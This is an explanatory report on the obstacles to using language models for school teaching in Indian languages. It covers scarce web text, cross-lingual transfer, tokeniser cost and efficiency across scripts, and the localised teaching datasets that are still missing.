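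Language-detection errors that hardly affect an English collection can fill a small language's collection with text in other languages. Suppose a crawl has a billion pages, of which 1,000 are in Santali. GlotLID, a language detector, had an average false positive rate of 0.006% in a comparison covering 1,351 languages. If it wrongly labelled that share of the other pages as Santali, the "Santali" collection would have about 60,000 false pages and at most 1,000 real ones. Raising the detector's confidence threshold can remove false pages, but it also removes real Santali. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a blog post about the same work, describes one such error, in which a detector labelled an English newspaper reference about the names of Nigerian states as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

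Using a large language model as the detector would not have solved this. In a smaller comparison by Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 66.6 on African languages, while GlotLID scored 90.6.

Filtering rules can also discard good text if nobody adapts them to the language. Hindi sentences usually end with a vertical stroke, so a rule that accepts only sentences ending in full stops would reject well-edited Hindi. Fatimah and colleagues tuned their rules to Hindi, which requires enough sample text to test each rule and someone who knows the language.

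The quality scores for the GigaLekh corpus suggest that little of the Hindi web resembles teaching material. A language model rated 320,000 documents on a five-level scale of educational usefulness, and a smaller model trained to imitate those ratings then scored the whole corpus. Documents at level 3 or above contained about 49 billion tokens, but those at the top level contained only 164 million, less than 0.2% of the corpus. The scores are a model's judgements, so they are only a rough guide to what a Hindi teacher would find useful.

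Machine-translated pages are harder to remove. A shopping or travel site can publish itself in twenty languages at almost no cost. Its pages pass the usual filtering rules because they have normal punctuation and common words. In a language with few human-written pages, a handful of these sites could supply much of the corpus, and the model then learns the translation software's mistakes as ordinary usage. Khan and Khapra list poorly translated content among the web's problems but don't say how common it is. It is one reason people checked each website for the verified part of Sangraha.

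Some corpora also deliberately include translations, so their totals are a poor measure of how much original writing there is. *PARAM-1 BharatGen 2.9B Model* (2025) reports 1.52 trillion tokens of Hindi from scanned books, government-funded translations and web collections that include Sangraha. This is about 17 times the size of GigaLekh, which drew on existing public datasets and new web crawls. Scans and translations may account for most of the difference, but so could repeated text and different ways of counting tokens.

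### Vocabulary, grammar, facts and style

Scarcity affects rare words first. A school term that occurs once in every million words of a language would appear about 1,540 times in FineWeb2's Marathi text, in many different sentences. In the Santali text, it would be expected to appear 0.8 times, with a 45% chance of not appearing at all. The real chance of its being absent is higher, because a specialised word tends to occur several times in one document and nowhere else. A model that lacks the term may use a Hindi or English word, describe the idea in a roundabout way or make up a word. The result can be understandable but still differ from the wording in the pupils' textbook.

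A model can lack local vocabulary even in a widely spoken language. Vaidya and colleagues mention a test in which Microsoft's Bing Chat, which used GPT-4, did not produce the local words for footwear in Latin American Spanish.

A model needs less text to learn grammar than facts, because the same grammatical patterns recur in nearly every sentence. Even a small amount of text contains many examples of the usual word order and the most common word endings, though an uncommon verb form may appear too rarely for the model to learn it. Khan and Khapra observed that English models adapted to Indian languages often wrote reasonably well but were weak on facts. GPT-5's better results on IndicParam's language questions are consistent with this, though those questions don't test writing.

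A fact appears in text less often than the words used to express it. A model's Telugu training text may contain "Tamil Nadu", "hill" and "town" thousands of times but never mention that Yercaud is a hill town in Tamil Nadu. When Khan and Khapra asked GPT-3.5 about Yercaud, it recognised the place in English but gave wildly inaccurate answers in Hindi and Telugu. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models may well answer correctly, but the example still shows that a model can learn a fact in one language and fail to produce it in another.

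A model's style depends on who wrote its training text. One trained mostly on scripture or news can write grammatical sentences that are unsuitable for a class of eight-year-olds. Forms of address are also difficult. Hindi has three words for "you", and a teacher who switched between them at random would sound odd or rude. Gupta and colleagues found that models tutoring in Czech switched between formal and informal language so often that it became distracting. They suggest that the language of Czech classrooms is probably missing from the internet, although far more text is available in Czech than in most Indian languages.

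### What a model can borrow from other languages

A model can carry knowledge from one language to another (cross-lingual transfer) because it uses the same parameters for all its languages. If it represents "evaporation" similarly in English and Hindi, what it learns from English text about heat and evaporation also improves its predictions in Hindi. Names, numerals, borrowed words and bilingual pages help to connect the two languages. Related languages have more of these connections, and a shared script makes them easier to find.

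Fatimah and colleagues came fairly close to testing this directly. They trained two small Hindi models, each with about 670 million parameters, on similar amounts of text. One was trained only on Hindi, with five passes through its corpus. The other was trained on half Hindi and half English, with the Hindi drawn from the better-scored half of the corpus. The bilingual model scored higher on a set of school science questions (29% against 25%) and on a Hindi version of MMLU (27% against 26%). Their rounded scores on the other four tests were the same. The gains are small, and these scores are close to what guessing would produce. The bilingual model also had a different training schedule and plenty of mathematics and reasoning in its English text, so language mixing may explain only part of its advantage.

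The Dogri result is stronger evidence in one respect, because GPT-5 could hardly have learned to answer nearly half of a set of university-level questions from a few hundred thousand words of Dogri. OpenAI has not published the model's training data, which may contain much more Dogri than FineWeb2 does, but GPT-5 probably also relied on its training in Hindi and English.

Models do worse in a language when they can transfer less from other languages in their training text. Vaidya and colleagues describe a study of 20 Indian languages in which performance dropped sharply for Santali and Sindhi. The researchers attributed this to the lack of a shared script and of a closely related language in the training text. That explanation fits Santali well but Sindhi less well, because Sindhi is related to Hindi and, like Urdu, is usually written in an extended form of the Arabic script.

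All of this evidence is indirect. It shows that learning in one language can help in another, but test scores can't show whether a model holds one shared concept of evaporation or several linked ones. Gupta and colleagues also found that instructions in the pupil's language seldom worked better than instructions in English, which suggests that the models learned to follow instructions largely from English.

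Transfer from other languages helps a model more with reading than with writing. To understand a question in Santali, a model may need only a few familiar words, a borrowed term and the context. If it has to choose among four answers, a partial understanding may be enough. To write a reply, it has to produce every word with the right ending, and it can't learn Santali verb endings from English text. Even if a model got 98% of words right and its errors were independent, a 100-word explanation would have only a 13% chance of containing no mistake. An error also becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next word, so it can lead to others.

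Published ratings don't show the gap between how well a model understands a language and how well it writes it. Vaidya and colleagues gave Hindi and six other languages the same grade for understanding as for writing, but each grade is relative to other languages. The grades could therefore be the same even if models wrote every language worse than they understood it.

### Competition for room in the model

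Sharing parameters between languages can also make a model worse in those with little training text. Each training step adjusts parameters that several languages use, so a change that improves predictions in English can make those in Santali worse. Most of the text is in English or another high-resource language, so most of the adjustments favour those languages. Researchers call the resulting loss the "curse of multilinguality". It should be worst in small models, which have the fewest parameters to share.

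The Hindi models offer some support for the idea that a small model can make better use of its size by concentrating on one or two languages. On a combined score where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result, Fatimah and colleagues' bilingual model scored 9.94 and their Hindi-only model scored 8.70. Qwen3-0.6B, a multilingual model of similar size that took about 100 times as much computation to train, scored 4.08.

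The results on individual tests are less encouraging for schools. The paper's text reports that both Hindi models beat the small Qwen models on five of six tests, but its final table shows the bilingual model ahead of Qwen3-0.6B on only four. The bilingual model scored lower on MILU (28% against 30%) and MMLU (27% against 31%), the two tests closest to school knowledge. It scored higher on everyday reasoning, sentence completion and school science, but all these models are far too weak to write lessons.

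The comparison also can't separate competition between languages from other causes. Fatimah and colleagues chose their Hindi text carefully, while the makers of Qwen have not disclosed how much Hindi their model read. Within the Hindi pair, replacing half the Hindi with English helped more than it hurt. The researchers thought the English might have weakened the model's knowledge of Indian customs, because the Hindi-only model did better during training on a test of everyday cultural knowledge, but in the final table both models score 58% on that test.

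Concentrating a model's training on one language is practical only if that language has enough text. Fatimah and colleagues could repeat their Hindi corpus five times to reach about 375 billion tokens. Repeating Santali's 0.8 million words five times would give 4 million words, and a model learns less from each further repetition.

### Does more text mean better performance?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that performance "somewhat corresponds" to the amount of text in a language. They tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on teaching tasks and averaged the scores across the models and three of the tasks. English scored 70.9%, Ukrainian 67.8%, Arabic 67.4%, Farsi 66.2%, Hindi 63.1%, Czech 55.3% and Telugu 49.7%. English has the highest score and the largest share of Common Crawl, Telugu has the lowest score and the smallest share, and Hindi is below Ukrainian, Arabic and Farsi on both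 measures. The Czech figures are harder to use because the Czech row of the data lists an impossible 566 million Wikipedia articles and may contain other misprints.

The benefit of extra text appears to shrink as the amount grows. English has about 60 times Arabic's share of pages but scored only 3.5 points higher, while Hindi has about ten times Telugu's share and scored 13.4 points higher. Much of Telugu's low average comes from two models that don't list Telugu as a supported language. The researchers also used machine translation to produce the tasks in each language, so some of the gaps may come from bad translations.

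IndicParam allows a rougher check on smaller languages. The table compares the number of words in FineWeb2 with GPT-5's lead over the small model Qwen2.5-3B. This lead depends less on the difficulty of the exam papers than a model's score alone does. Maheshwari and colleagues give no word count for Rajasthani.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (millions) | Words per speaker | GPT-5's lead (points) |
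|---|---|---|---|
| Nepali | 1,642.9 | 84.7 | 16.3 |
| Marathi | 1,541.2 | 15.6 | 20.5 |
| Gujarati | 934.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Odia | 333.8 | 7.8 | 19.9 |
| Sanskrit | 16.9 | 5.5 | 22.9 |
| Maithili | 14.0 | 1.0 | 14.6 |
| Konkani | 2.8 | 1.1 | 7.6 |
| Santali | 0.8 | 0.1 | 7.3 |
| Bodo | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Dogri | 0.6 | 0.2 | 13.6 |

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The number of words has a rank correlation of only 0.32 with GPT-5's plain score and 0.62 with its lead. More text seems to go with better performance once the difficulty of the papers is partly accounted for, but with ten languages, even the higher figure could be due to chance.

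Some exceptions fit the idea of transfer. Maithili is related to both Hindi and Nepali, and GPT-5's lead in it is nearly as large as in Nepali, even though Maithili has less than 1% as much text. GPT-5's lead is largest in Sanskrit, which has only 16.9 million words. Scholars have long written about Sanskrit literature and grammar in English and Hindi, so GPT-5 may have learned many of the answers from those languages.

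Konkani doesn't fit this pattern. GPT-5's lead was only 7.6 points, against 13.6 in Dogri, even though Konkani has more than four times as much text. Konkani is also closely related to Marathi, which is among the best supplied languages in the table, and the Konkani papers use Devanagari, the script of both Marathi and Hindi. GPT-5 should therefore have been able to use much of what it learned from those languages. The Konkani questions may cover more obscure subjects, since about 97% of them test facts and only 2.5% test language, compared with 18.3% testing language in Dogri.

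## Why do Indian scripts need more tokens, and does it matter?

A tokeniser splits text into tokens before a model processes it. Most tokenisers have far fewer tokens for Kannada or Odia than for English, so they split the same sentence into more tokens. Companies charge by the token and models write one token at a time, so a lesson in Kannada costs more and takes longer to produce. It is less clear whether the extra splitting also makes the lesson worse.

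### How a tokeniser gets its tokens

Most current models use byte-pair encoding (BPE) to build their vocabulary of tokens. Computers store text as bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Kannada or Devanagari character takes three. BPE starts with 256 tokens, one for each possible byte, and a large sample of text. A program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and then repeats the process. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early on, and "th" and "e" a little later. The program stops when the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance, such as 100,277 tokens for GPT-4 or 200,019 for GPT-4o. Developers do this before pretraining, and the model normally keeps the same vocabulary afterwards.

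Each merge joins the most frequent pair in the whole sample, so a language that is rare in the sample gets few merges. Common Crawl has about 3,000 times as many pages in English as in Kannada. In a sample with those proportions, a pair that occurs once on every Kannada page would have the same count as an English pair that occurs once on one page in 3,000, so fairly unusual English words would get their own tokens before common Kannada syllables did.

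Developers can avoid this by adding more Kannada to the sample, but they don't always do the same for other scripts. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) reports that the vocabulary of Mistral-Nemo, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 131,072 tokens, none from the Odia script. The model needs 99 tokens for a 37-character Odia sentence stating that Odia is the official language of Odisha.

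The Kannada word for multiplication, ಗುಣಾಕಾರ (guṇākāra), has seven Unicode characters, because the vowel signs count separately. Each character takes three bytes in UTF-8, so without merges a byte-level tokeniser would need 21 tokens for the word. "Multiplication" has 14 bytes, and many tokenisers probably have a single token for it.

| Merges available | Tokens for ಗುಣಾಕಾರ |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
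| The two opening bytes that six of the characters share | 15 |
| All three bytes of every character | 7 |
| Also ಕಾರ (kāra), which occurs in the words for "division" and "government" | 5 |
| The whole word | 1 |

Published tests give averages over many words rather than a count for this word, but its length is typical. *BHARATI* (2026), which presents tokenisers for Indian languages, reports an average of 19.86 bytes per Kannada word in its test sentences. GPT-2's 2019 tokeniser used 19.11 tokens per word, so it had learned almost no Kannada merges. In Shravan's tests on other sentences, Llama 3.1 8B used 14.90 tokens per Kannada word, while the vocabulary OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o used 3.30.

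Some tokenisers also cut text into chunks before BPE starts, and no merge can cross a cut, however much Kannada is in the sample. GPT-2's rule keeps runs of letters together, but Unicode classes Indian vowel signs as marks, not letters. The rule therefore cuts ಗುಣಾಕಾರ into seven chunks, so the word always takes at least seven tokens. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) examines this problem and presents a tokeniser that uses 1.69 tokens per Nepali word, the fewest among the tested tokenisers suitable for writing text, with a quarter of the vocabulary of the next best.

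### Tokens per word and tokens per sentence

Researchers usually report fertility, the number of tokens divided by the number of words. It is a poor way to compare languages, because some express more in a single word than others. Kannada attaches endings where English uses separate words, so "in the school" is the single word ಶಾಲೆಯಲ್ಲಿ. If a tokeniser used six tokens for the Kannada and three for the English, the Kannada would have twice as many tokens, but its fertility would be six times as high.

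Counting the tokens in a sentence and its translation gives a fairer comparison. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) did this in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, using 2,009 professionally translated sentences from the FLORES-200 collection. On GPT-4o's tokeniser, the Kannada sentences took 1.98 times as many tokens as the English ones. Shravan's fertility figures for the same sentences would suggest 2.7 times.

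For Hindi, fertility instead understates the extra tokens needed, because Hindi uses more words than English. Sharma (2026), in *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens*, counted 25,643 Hindi words, 21,901 English words and 16,975 Sanskrit words in 1,012 of these sentences. Hindi's fertility on GPT-4o's tokeniser is only 1.34 times that of English, but its sentences take 1.57 times as many tokens. Comparing tokens per sentence may still slightly overstate how many more tokens Indian languages need, since translations tend to be longer than originals.

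The table gives the number of tokens for each language divided by the number for English on the same tokeniser, as measured by Arimbur and colleagues.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam 1 | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Nepali | 4.77 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.53 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Maithili | 4.88 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.64 |
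| Gujarati | 7.67 | 1.79 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Kannada | 8.87 | 1.98 | 1.23 | 1.52 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.16 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's tokeniser software uses the same vocabulary for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o. The tokenisers of Claude and Gemini are not public. FLORES-200 does not include Bodo, Dogri or Konkani.

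In March 2024, Khan and Khapra wrote that English-centred models generated up to four times as many tokens for content in Indian languages as for the same content in English. By this measure, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, needed more than four times as many for every language in the table. GPT-4o's tokeniser needs less than four times as many for all of them except Odia and Santali.

### The cost of one lesson plan

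Suppose a teacher asks GPT-5 for a 900-word lesson plan and supplies 3,000 words of instructions and textbook passages. *LLMersion* (2026), a proposal for AI language tutoring on cheap computers, uses the common estimate of 0.75 English words per token. At that rate, the English version takes 4,000 tokens of input and 1,200 of output. The same content in Kannada takes 7,920 tokens of input and 2,376 of output.

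Arimbur and colleagues list GPT-5's price in November 2026 as $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At their exchange rate of 94.4 rupees to the dollar, the plan costs about 1.6 rupees in English and 3.2 in Kannada. With GPT-4's tokeniser and the same prices, the Kannada plan would have cost 14 rupees. These estimates leave out any hidden reasoning, which companies usually bill as output.

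One teacher would hardly notice the extra cost, but a state might. If 100,000 teachers each made 200 plans a year, working in Kannada would add about 31 million rupees ($330,000) a year.

The choice of model affects the price more than the language does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If that model uses the same tokeniser as GPT-5, the Kannada plan would cost about 19 rupees. On Sarvam 105B it would cost about 0.2 rupees, assuming Sarvam's paid service uses its publicly released tokeniser. Arimbur and colleagues did not test whether the cheaper model's answers are as good.

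Waiting time depends on the number of output tokens and the speed of the computer. *LLMersion* cites speeds of 5 to 15 tokens per second for a model with 3 billion parameters on a basic laptop. At 10 tokens per second, the English plan takes about two minutes. The Kannada plan takes about 14 minutes with the tokeniser of Qwen2.5, a family of open models that includes a 3-billion-parameter version. That is a long wait in front of a class, but much less than the 45–90 minutes teachers typically spent preparing a plan themselves in *Shiksha Copilot* (2025), a study of an AI lesson-planning tool.

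Extra tokens also leave less room for textbook passages, because the request, the passages and the reply must all fit into the model's context window. Sarvam 1 has a window of 8,192 tokens, which can hold the Kannada plan plus passages equivalent to about 3,400 English words when the model uses its own tokeniser. The plan alone would need about 8,600 tokens with Qwen2.5's tokeniser, too many to fit. Context length is no longer much of a constraint for the largest models. GPT-6 Astra's window of 1,050,000 tokens would hold the Kannada equivalent of about 400,000 English words at GPT-5's ratio, which is far more than a school textbook contains. The user still pays for every input token, however.

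### Does heavy splitting make answers worse?

Heavy splitting probably does some harm when a language has almost no tokens of its own, but fewer tokens don't reliably mean better answers. Splitting could plausibly hurt in two ways. A single byte of a Kannada character means nothing, so the model has to learn how bytes combine before it can learn what a word means. Developers also often train for a fixed number of tokens, which covers less text when each word takes more tokens.

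Tests of existing models suggest that they are less accurate in languages that need more tokens per word. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Token Tax*, tested models on school and university subjects in 16 African languages. For each of 10 models in each of five subjects, they compared accuracy with fertility (tokens per word) across the languages. Accuracy fell as fertility rose in all 50 comparisons, but only 12 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points.

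A shortage of text could produce the same pattern even if splitting words into more tokens did no harm. A language with little text gets few merges in the tokeniser and also gives the model little to learn from, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. GPT-5's results on the IndicParam exams also count against a simple link between token counts and performance. Its tokeniser uses nearly three times as many tokens for Odia as for Gujarati, yet GPT-5 scored higher in Odia and had a larger lead over a small model there.

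Experiments that change only the tokeniser are more informative. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compares models of about 1.3 billion parameters, trained with 54 different tokenisers, on how well they predict text in 31 languages, including Tamil and Bengali. Leaving any of the 31 languages out of the tokeniser's training sample made predictions in that language worse.

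However, giving scarce languages a larger share of the sample did not help them. When Tamil got the largest share, predictions worsened more in Tamil than in any other language. Meister and colleagues suspect that the models had too little Tamil text to learn how to use the extra tokens. The decline was about half as large when training did not repeat any text.

They also found that tokenisers using fewer tokens tended to give better predictions, but much of this advantage may have come from fitting more text into the same training budget. After they adjusted for the amount of text, the link was significant under only one of four methods.

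Other research is similarly mixed. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (2026) compared 29 measures of tokenisers and reached the conclusion in its title. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) found that packing more text into each token helps up to a point and then hurts. Low-resource languages are usually below that point, so packing in more text would probably help them. According to a review in *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026), one set of experiments found that the benefit was clearest for writing tasks and small models. A school that runs a small model on its own laptop to write lessons meets both conditions.

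A fairer vocabulary may not help a model carry knowledge from one language to another. von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested this with 39 models trained on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They kept the vocabulary at about 64,000 tokens but divided it among 419, 20, five or two languages. When fewer languages shared the vocabulary, the models represented a sentence and its translation similarly earlier in processing. But adding English to the training text had nearly the same effect under all four tokenisers, helping French and hurting Arabic and Chinese. None of these languages is Indian, but the result suggests that more Ol Chiki tokens would not by themselves help a model use its knowledge of Hindi in Santali.

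### How far newer vocabularies have closed the gap

For most large Indian languages, a good current tokeniser needs 1.2 to 2 times as many tokens as it does for English, compared with 5 to 9 times for GPT-4's. As a result, typing Kannada in Roman letters no longer saves many tokens. Arimbur and colleagues found that it cut the number of tokens by three quarters on GPT-4's tokeniser, but by only 5% on GPT-4o's. On Sarvam 30B's, Roman letters take 24% more tokens than Kannada script.

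Tokenisers built for Indian languages bring token counts closest to those for English, but they can be inefficient for English itself and for languages they don't cover. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam 1* describes a model with a vocabulary of 68,096 tokens, covering ten Indian languages and English. By Shravan's count, 73% of these tokens contain characters from Indian scripts. The tokeniser uses 17% more tokens for English text than GPT-4o's does, which makes the Sarvam 1 ratios in the table look slightly better than they should. Santali and Urdu are not among the ten Indian languages, and the tokeniser splits both into many tokens.

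Sarvam AI reports that the model scored 44.5% on a Kannada version of MMLU, compared with 37.2% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has four times as many parameters. The tokeniser may not be the reason for the higher score, because the company also trained the model on far more Indian-language text than general-purpose models usually get.

Developers can also improve an existing vocabulary. Shravan cut GPT-4o's vocabulary to 131,072 tokens and replaced 2,372 tokens that almost never occurred in a large sample of Indian text. Most of the replacements were pieces of Indian words. Odia fell from 6.79 tokens per word to 4.13, and English hardly changed. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding tokens to another model's vocabulary, which reduced Kannada from 3.86 tokens per word to 2.34. The developers rejected a larger addition that would have cut the average further, partly because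 it would have made the model bigger.

The remaining gap is largest in the languages with the least text. Odia still takes five times as many tokens as English on GPT-4o's tokeniser, and Santali takes slightly more tokens than it did on GPT-4's. Sarvam 30B's ratio of 1.81 for Santali shows that a tokeniser can handle Ol Chiki efficiently if its developers include enough of the script. Santali then takes less computation to process, but a model still has to learn what the new tokens mean from very little Santali text.

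## What would a localised dataset for teaching contain, and what is missing?

A localised dataset comes from a particular language, place and curriculum, while a translated one starts from material written for pupils elsewhere. For schools in Karnataka, it would include the state's textbooks, the terms its examiners accept and the mistakes that Kannada-speaking children make. Developers have released some data of this kind for Hindi and English. Much of the rest is probably on paper, known only to teachers, or held by organisations that have reasons not to share it.

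### Why web text is a poor source of school language

School subjects give ordinary words narrow meanings. In everyday Hindi, *bal* and *shakti* can both mean strength, and a newspaper may use either. In a physics textbook, *bal* is force and *shakti* is power, and a pupil who swaps them loses marks. If a model is trained mainly on Hindi from news and entertainment sites, its training data will contain far more examples of the everyday usage than the technical one.

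Teaching material also follows an order, so a Class 4 problem can use only the words and methods that the class has already covered. Web pages on the same topic mostly assume an adult reader and carry no class label, so they give a model little evidence of what a nine-year-old in a particular state is supposed to know.

A language can have plenty of general text and still lack examples structured for teaching. *From Lexicon to AI* (Mantri, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) describes Hindi as still "resource-poor" in such examples, despite its large presence on the web. The low educational scores of the Hindi corpus GigaLekh also suggest this shortage.

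A model can also write fluently in a language but produce weaker teaching material in it. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (2025) reports that GPT-4 produced good lesson content in English but struggled in Kannada, while the Indian model Sarvam 2B wrote fluent Kannada that was weaker as teaching material. The two models differ in much more than their training data, so the comparison can't show how much Sarvam 2B would have gained from better teaching data.

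A sound lesson can still follow the wrong syllabus. Adam and Lester (2025) warn in *How Is AI Upgrading Teachers' Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?* that general-purpose models may draw on the curricula of rich countries and produce material that doesn't match national standards or exams.

### Textbooks

Textbooks are the most obvious remedy, and the national ones are easy to get. NCERT publishes its books online as PDFs, and schools under CBSE, a national exam board, use them. India also has more than 25 state boards, and a state's textbook body usually holds the books its schools use.

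In *GURUKUL AI*, Narang, Gosai and Singh (2026) turned NCERT's books for Classes 9 to 12 into a public set of 18,720 questions with answers. They extracted text from the English and Hindi PDFs and added past CBSE exam papers and material from commercial study sites such as Byju's and Vedantu. They labelled each item with its class, subject and chapter. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet then removed incomplete items, rewrote ambiguous ones and filled in missing parts, and people reviewed the results.

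Science accounts for 8,213 of the pairs, mathematics for 4,824, social science for 2,647, English for 1,998 and Hindi for 1,038. These are counts by school subject, so the Hindi pairs are questions for Hindi lessons. Narang and colleagues do not say how many of the science questions are in Hindi, which a Hindi-medium science teacher would want to know.

They also dropped every question that depends on a picture. This was reasonable for a text-only model, but it excludes much of geometry and any biology question about a labelled diagram. The GurukulAI website, which uses a model fine-tuned on the set, leaves out mathematics and physics because the model does poorly on multi-step problems.

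GurukulAI is of limited use for teaching in home languages because of the classes it covers. Under national policy, schools should teach in the home or local language until at least Grade 5, but the dataset starts at Class 9. It also covers the two languages for which teaching material is easiest to find. Narang and colleagues plan to add other classes and the state boards.

Copyright would probably hinder anyone who wants to do the same for a state's books. Narang and colleagues justify their use of NCERT's books and the study sites as fair use for non-commercial academic purposes. Fair use is an American doctrine, and India's Copyright Act has a more limited list of exceptions, including "fair dealing" for research. A company that sells a lesson-planning tool would have a weaker case than a university and would probably need permission from each state.

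Extracting text from scans and old fonts is a smaller but persistent problem. It is worst in mathematics, where a symbol's position on the page affects its meaning. If a program doesn't detect that the 2 in 3² is raised, it records 32, and the correct answer of 9 then looks wrong. A person has to check such pages against the original, which is slow in any language, and it is harder to find people who can do it in Santali.

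### Approved terms

A glossary of approved terms is much smaller than a set of textbooks and can correct a common kind of error. India's Commission for Scientific and Technical Terminology publishes official glossaries in Hindi and other Indian languages. Anuvadini, the state-owned translation company, has over 870 field-specific dictionaries, according to its chief executive, Chandrasekhar. He does not say which languages or school subjects they cover, or whether other developers can use them. An official term helps only if it matches the one in the pupils' textbook, so a tool also needs data on which terms each state's books use.

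Many languages with almost no web text have dictionaries. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, cite an estimate that 75% of the world's languages have one. They collected 194,792 entries pairing English with ten African languages, from 6,712 for Lingala to 33,605 for Zulu. The entries came from websites and from scanned books converted to text with OCR. Native speakers then checked them for scanning errors and wrong meanings.

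Belay and colleagues produced training data by giving the entries to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote conversations between a tutor and a learner about a word's meaning, use in a sentence, spelling or cultural background. They also made preference examples, which pair a good answer with a worse one from a smaller model, so that the model being trained learns to favour the good one. Of the 78,900 published items, about 68,700 are for training and about 10,100 for testing.

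The method could suit Santali or Bodo, which have very little running text. But AfriLangTutor teaches languages, not school subjects, and a dictionary entry for "evaporation" gives a tutor the word without an explanation a child could follow. The conversations also contain Lingala or Tigrinya text that Gemini generated, which may have mistakes that the dictionary can't prevent. Native speakers checked a random sample of 100 items per language and found the quality acceptable.

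### The same lesson in two languages

Lessons in both English and Kannada would show a model how to carry a good explanation from one language to the other, including where a teacher has to rearrange it. NCERT's English and Hindi textbooks are a natural source because they cover the same chapters. Anuvadini's translations of NCERT textbooks could provide parallel lessons in other languages. Chandrasekhar names Odia, Maithili, Santali and Dogri among the languages that stand to benefit from the company's partnership with NCERT.

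These translations would be valuable training data only after people had checked them for translation errors and matched the two versions passage by passage, because a translated book may split or reorder paragraphs.

The *Shiksha Copilot* project in Karnataka produced lesson plans in English and Kannada as part of its ordinary work, using 23 curators, educators who check and correct AI-written plans. If a state kept the plans in both languages and every correction, it would have a record of what teachers find wrong with a model's Kannada. It would need the curators' agreement and some way to pay for their time.

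### Text graded by reading level

A tool that writes for both Class 3 and Class 8 needs examples of text written for each level. Pratham Books, an Indian non-profit publisher, releases children's stories in many Indian languages under open licences on its StoryWeaver site, sorted into four reading levels. These stories are good evidence of what young children can read, but they contain few explanations of topics such as fractions or photosynthesis.

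Researchers at IIT Bombay maintain Hindi WordNet, a more specialised resource that records how Hindi words relate to one another, for instance that a mango is a kind of fruit. One project turned it into Hindi Shabdamitra, a school aid with five levels of simplified definitions. Mantri and colleagues later used the same database to generate 1,253,847 question-and-answer pairs and trained a Hindi tutoring model on them. WordNets exist for other Indian languages too, many of them built on the Hindi one.

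The tutoring model also has five levels, but they come from its instructions, not from graded text. It must write two or three simple sentences at the lowest level and ten or more, with technical terms, at the highest. Length is a crude guide to difficulty, because a child who easily reads a ten-sentence story may not understand a two-sentence definition that contains an unfamiliar word. To grade text properly, researchers would have to ask children in each language to read it, and test those who speak another language at home separately.

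### Pupils' mistakes and teachers' explanations

Children everywhere make some of the same mistakes, such as thinking 0.25 is larger than 0.3 because 25 is larger than 3. Other mistakes depend on the language. The Hindi for 59 is *unsaṭh*, literally "one less than sixty", so a child who catches only the "sixty" may write 69. A tutor trained on English mistakes would probably treat this as an arithmetic error rather than a misheard number.

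Such mistakes appear in exercise books and exam scripts across India, and schools, exam boards and education companies hold some of this material. Very little of it is in a form that a model can learn from. Someone has to transcribe the handwriting, remove personal details and label each mistake. Adam and Lester note that supplying marking guides and labelled examples adds to teachers' workload and requires advanced AI skills.

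Digital systems make data easier to collect but increase the privacy risk. DIKSHA, a government platform for teaching material, serves over 200 million students and teachers, according to NITI Aayog's *Charting India’s AI Policy Landscape in Education*. Oman Observer's *Can generative AI help bridge learning gaps in Indian schools?* mentions reports, including one by Human Rights Watch, that DIKSHA leaked personal data about students and teachers. Deleting names reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a composition about "my family" can identify a child in a small village. Recordings are even harder to anonymise, and a reading-test app in Gujarat had carried out more than 3.6 million spoken assessments by March 2025.

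Good explanations are even harder to collect than mistakes, because teachers mostly give them aloud without writing them down. A teacher in Odisha may have found over twenty years that Santali-speaking children understand division best by sharing out seeds, but this won't be recorded on any website.

Workshops could capture some of this knowledge. CEMCA's *The Role of Teachers in Refining AI* describes one in which Indian teachers used an AI tool to make Grade 9 mathematics resources, adapted them for their own classes and swapped them with other teachers for review. The tool produces open educational resources, which others may reuse, so this approach avoids most of the copyright problem. However, the workshop yields corrected AI drafts, which are not quite the same as the explanations teachers would have given on their own.

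### Local examples

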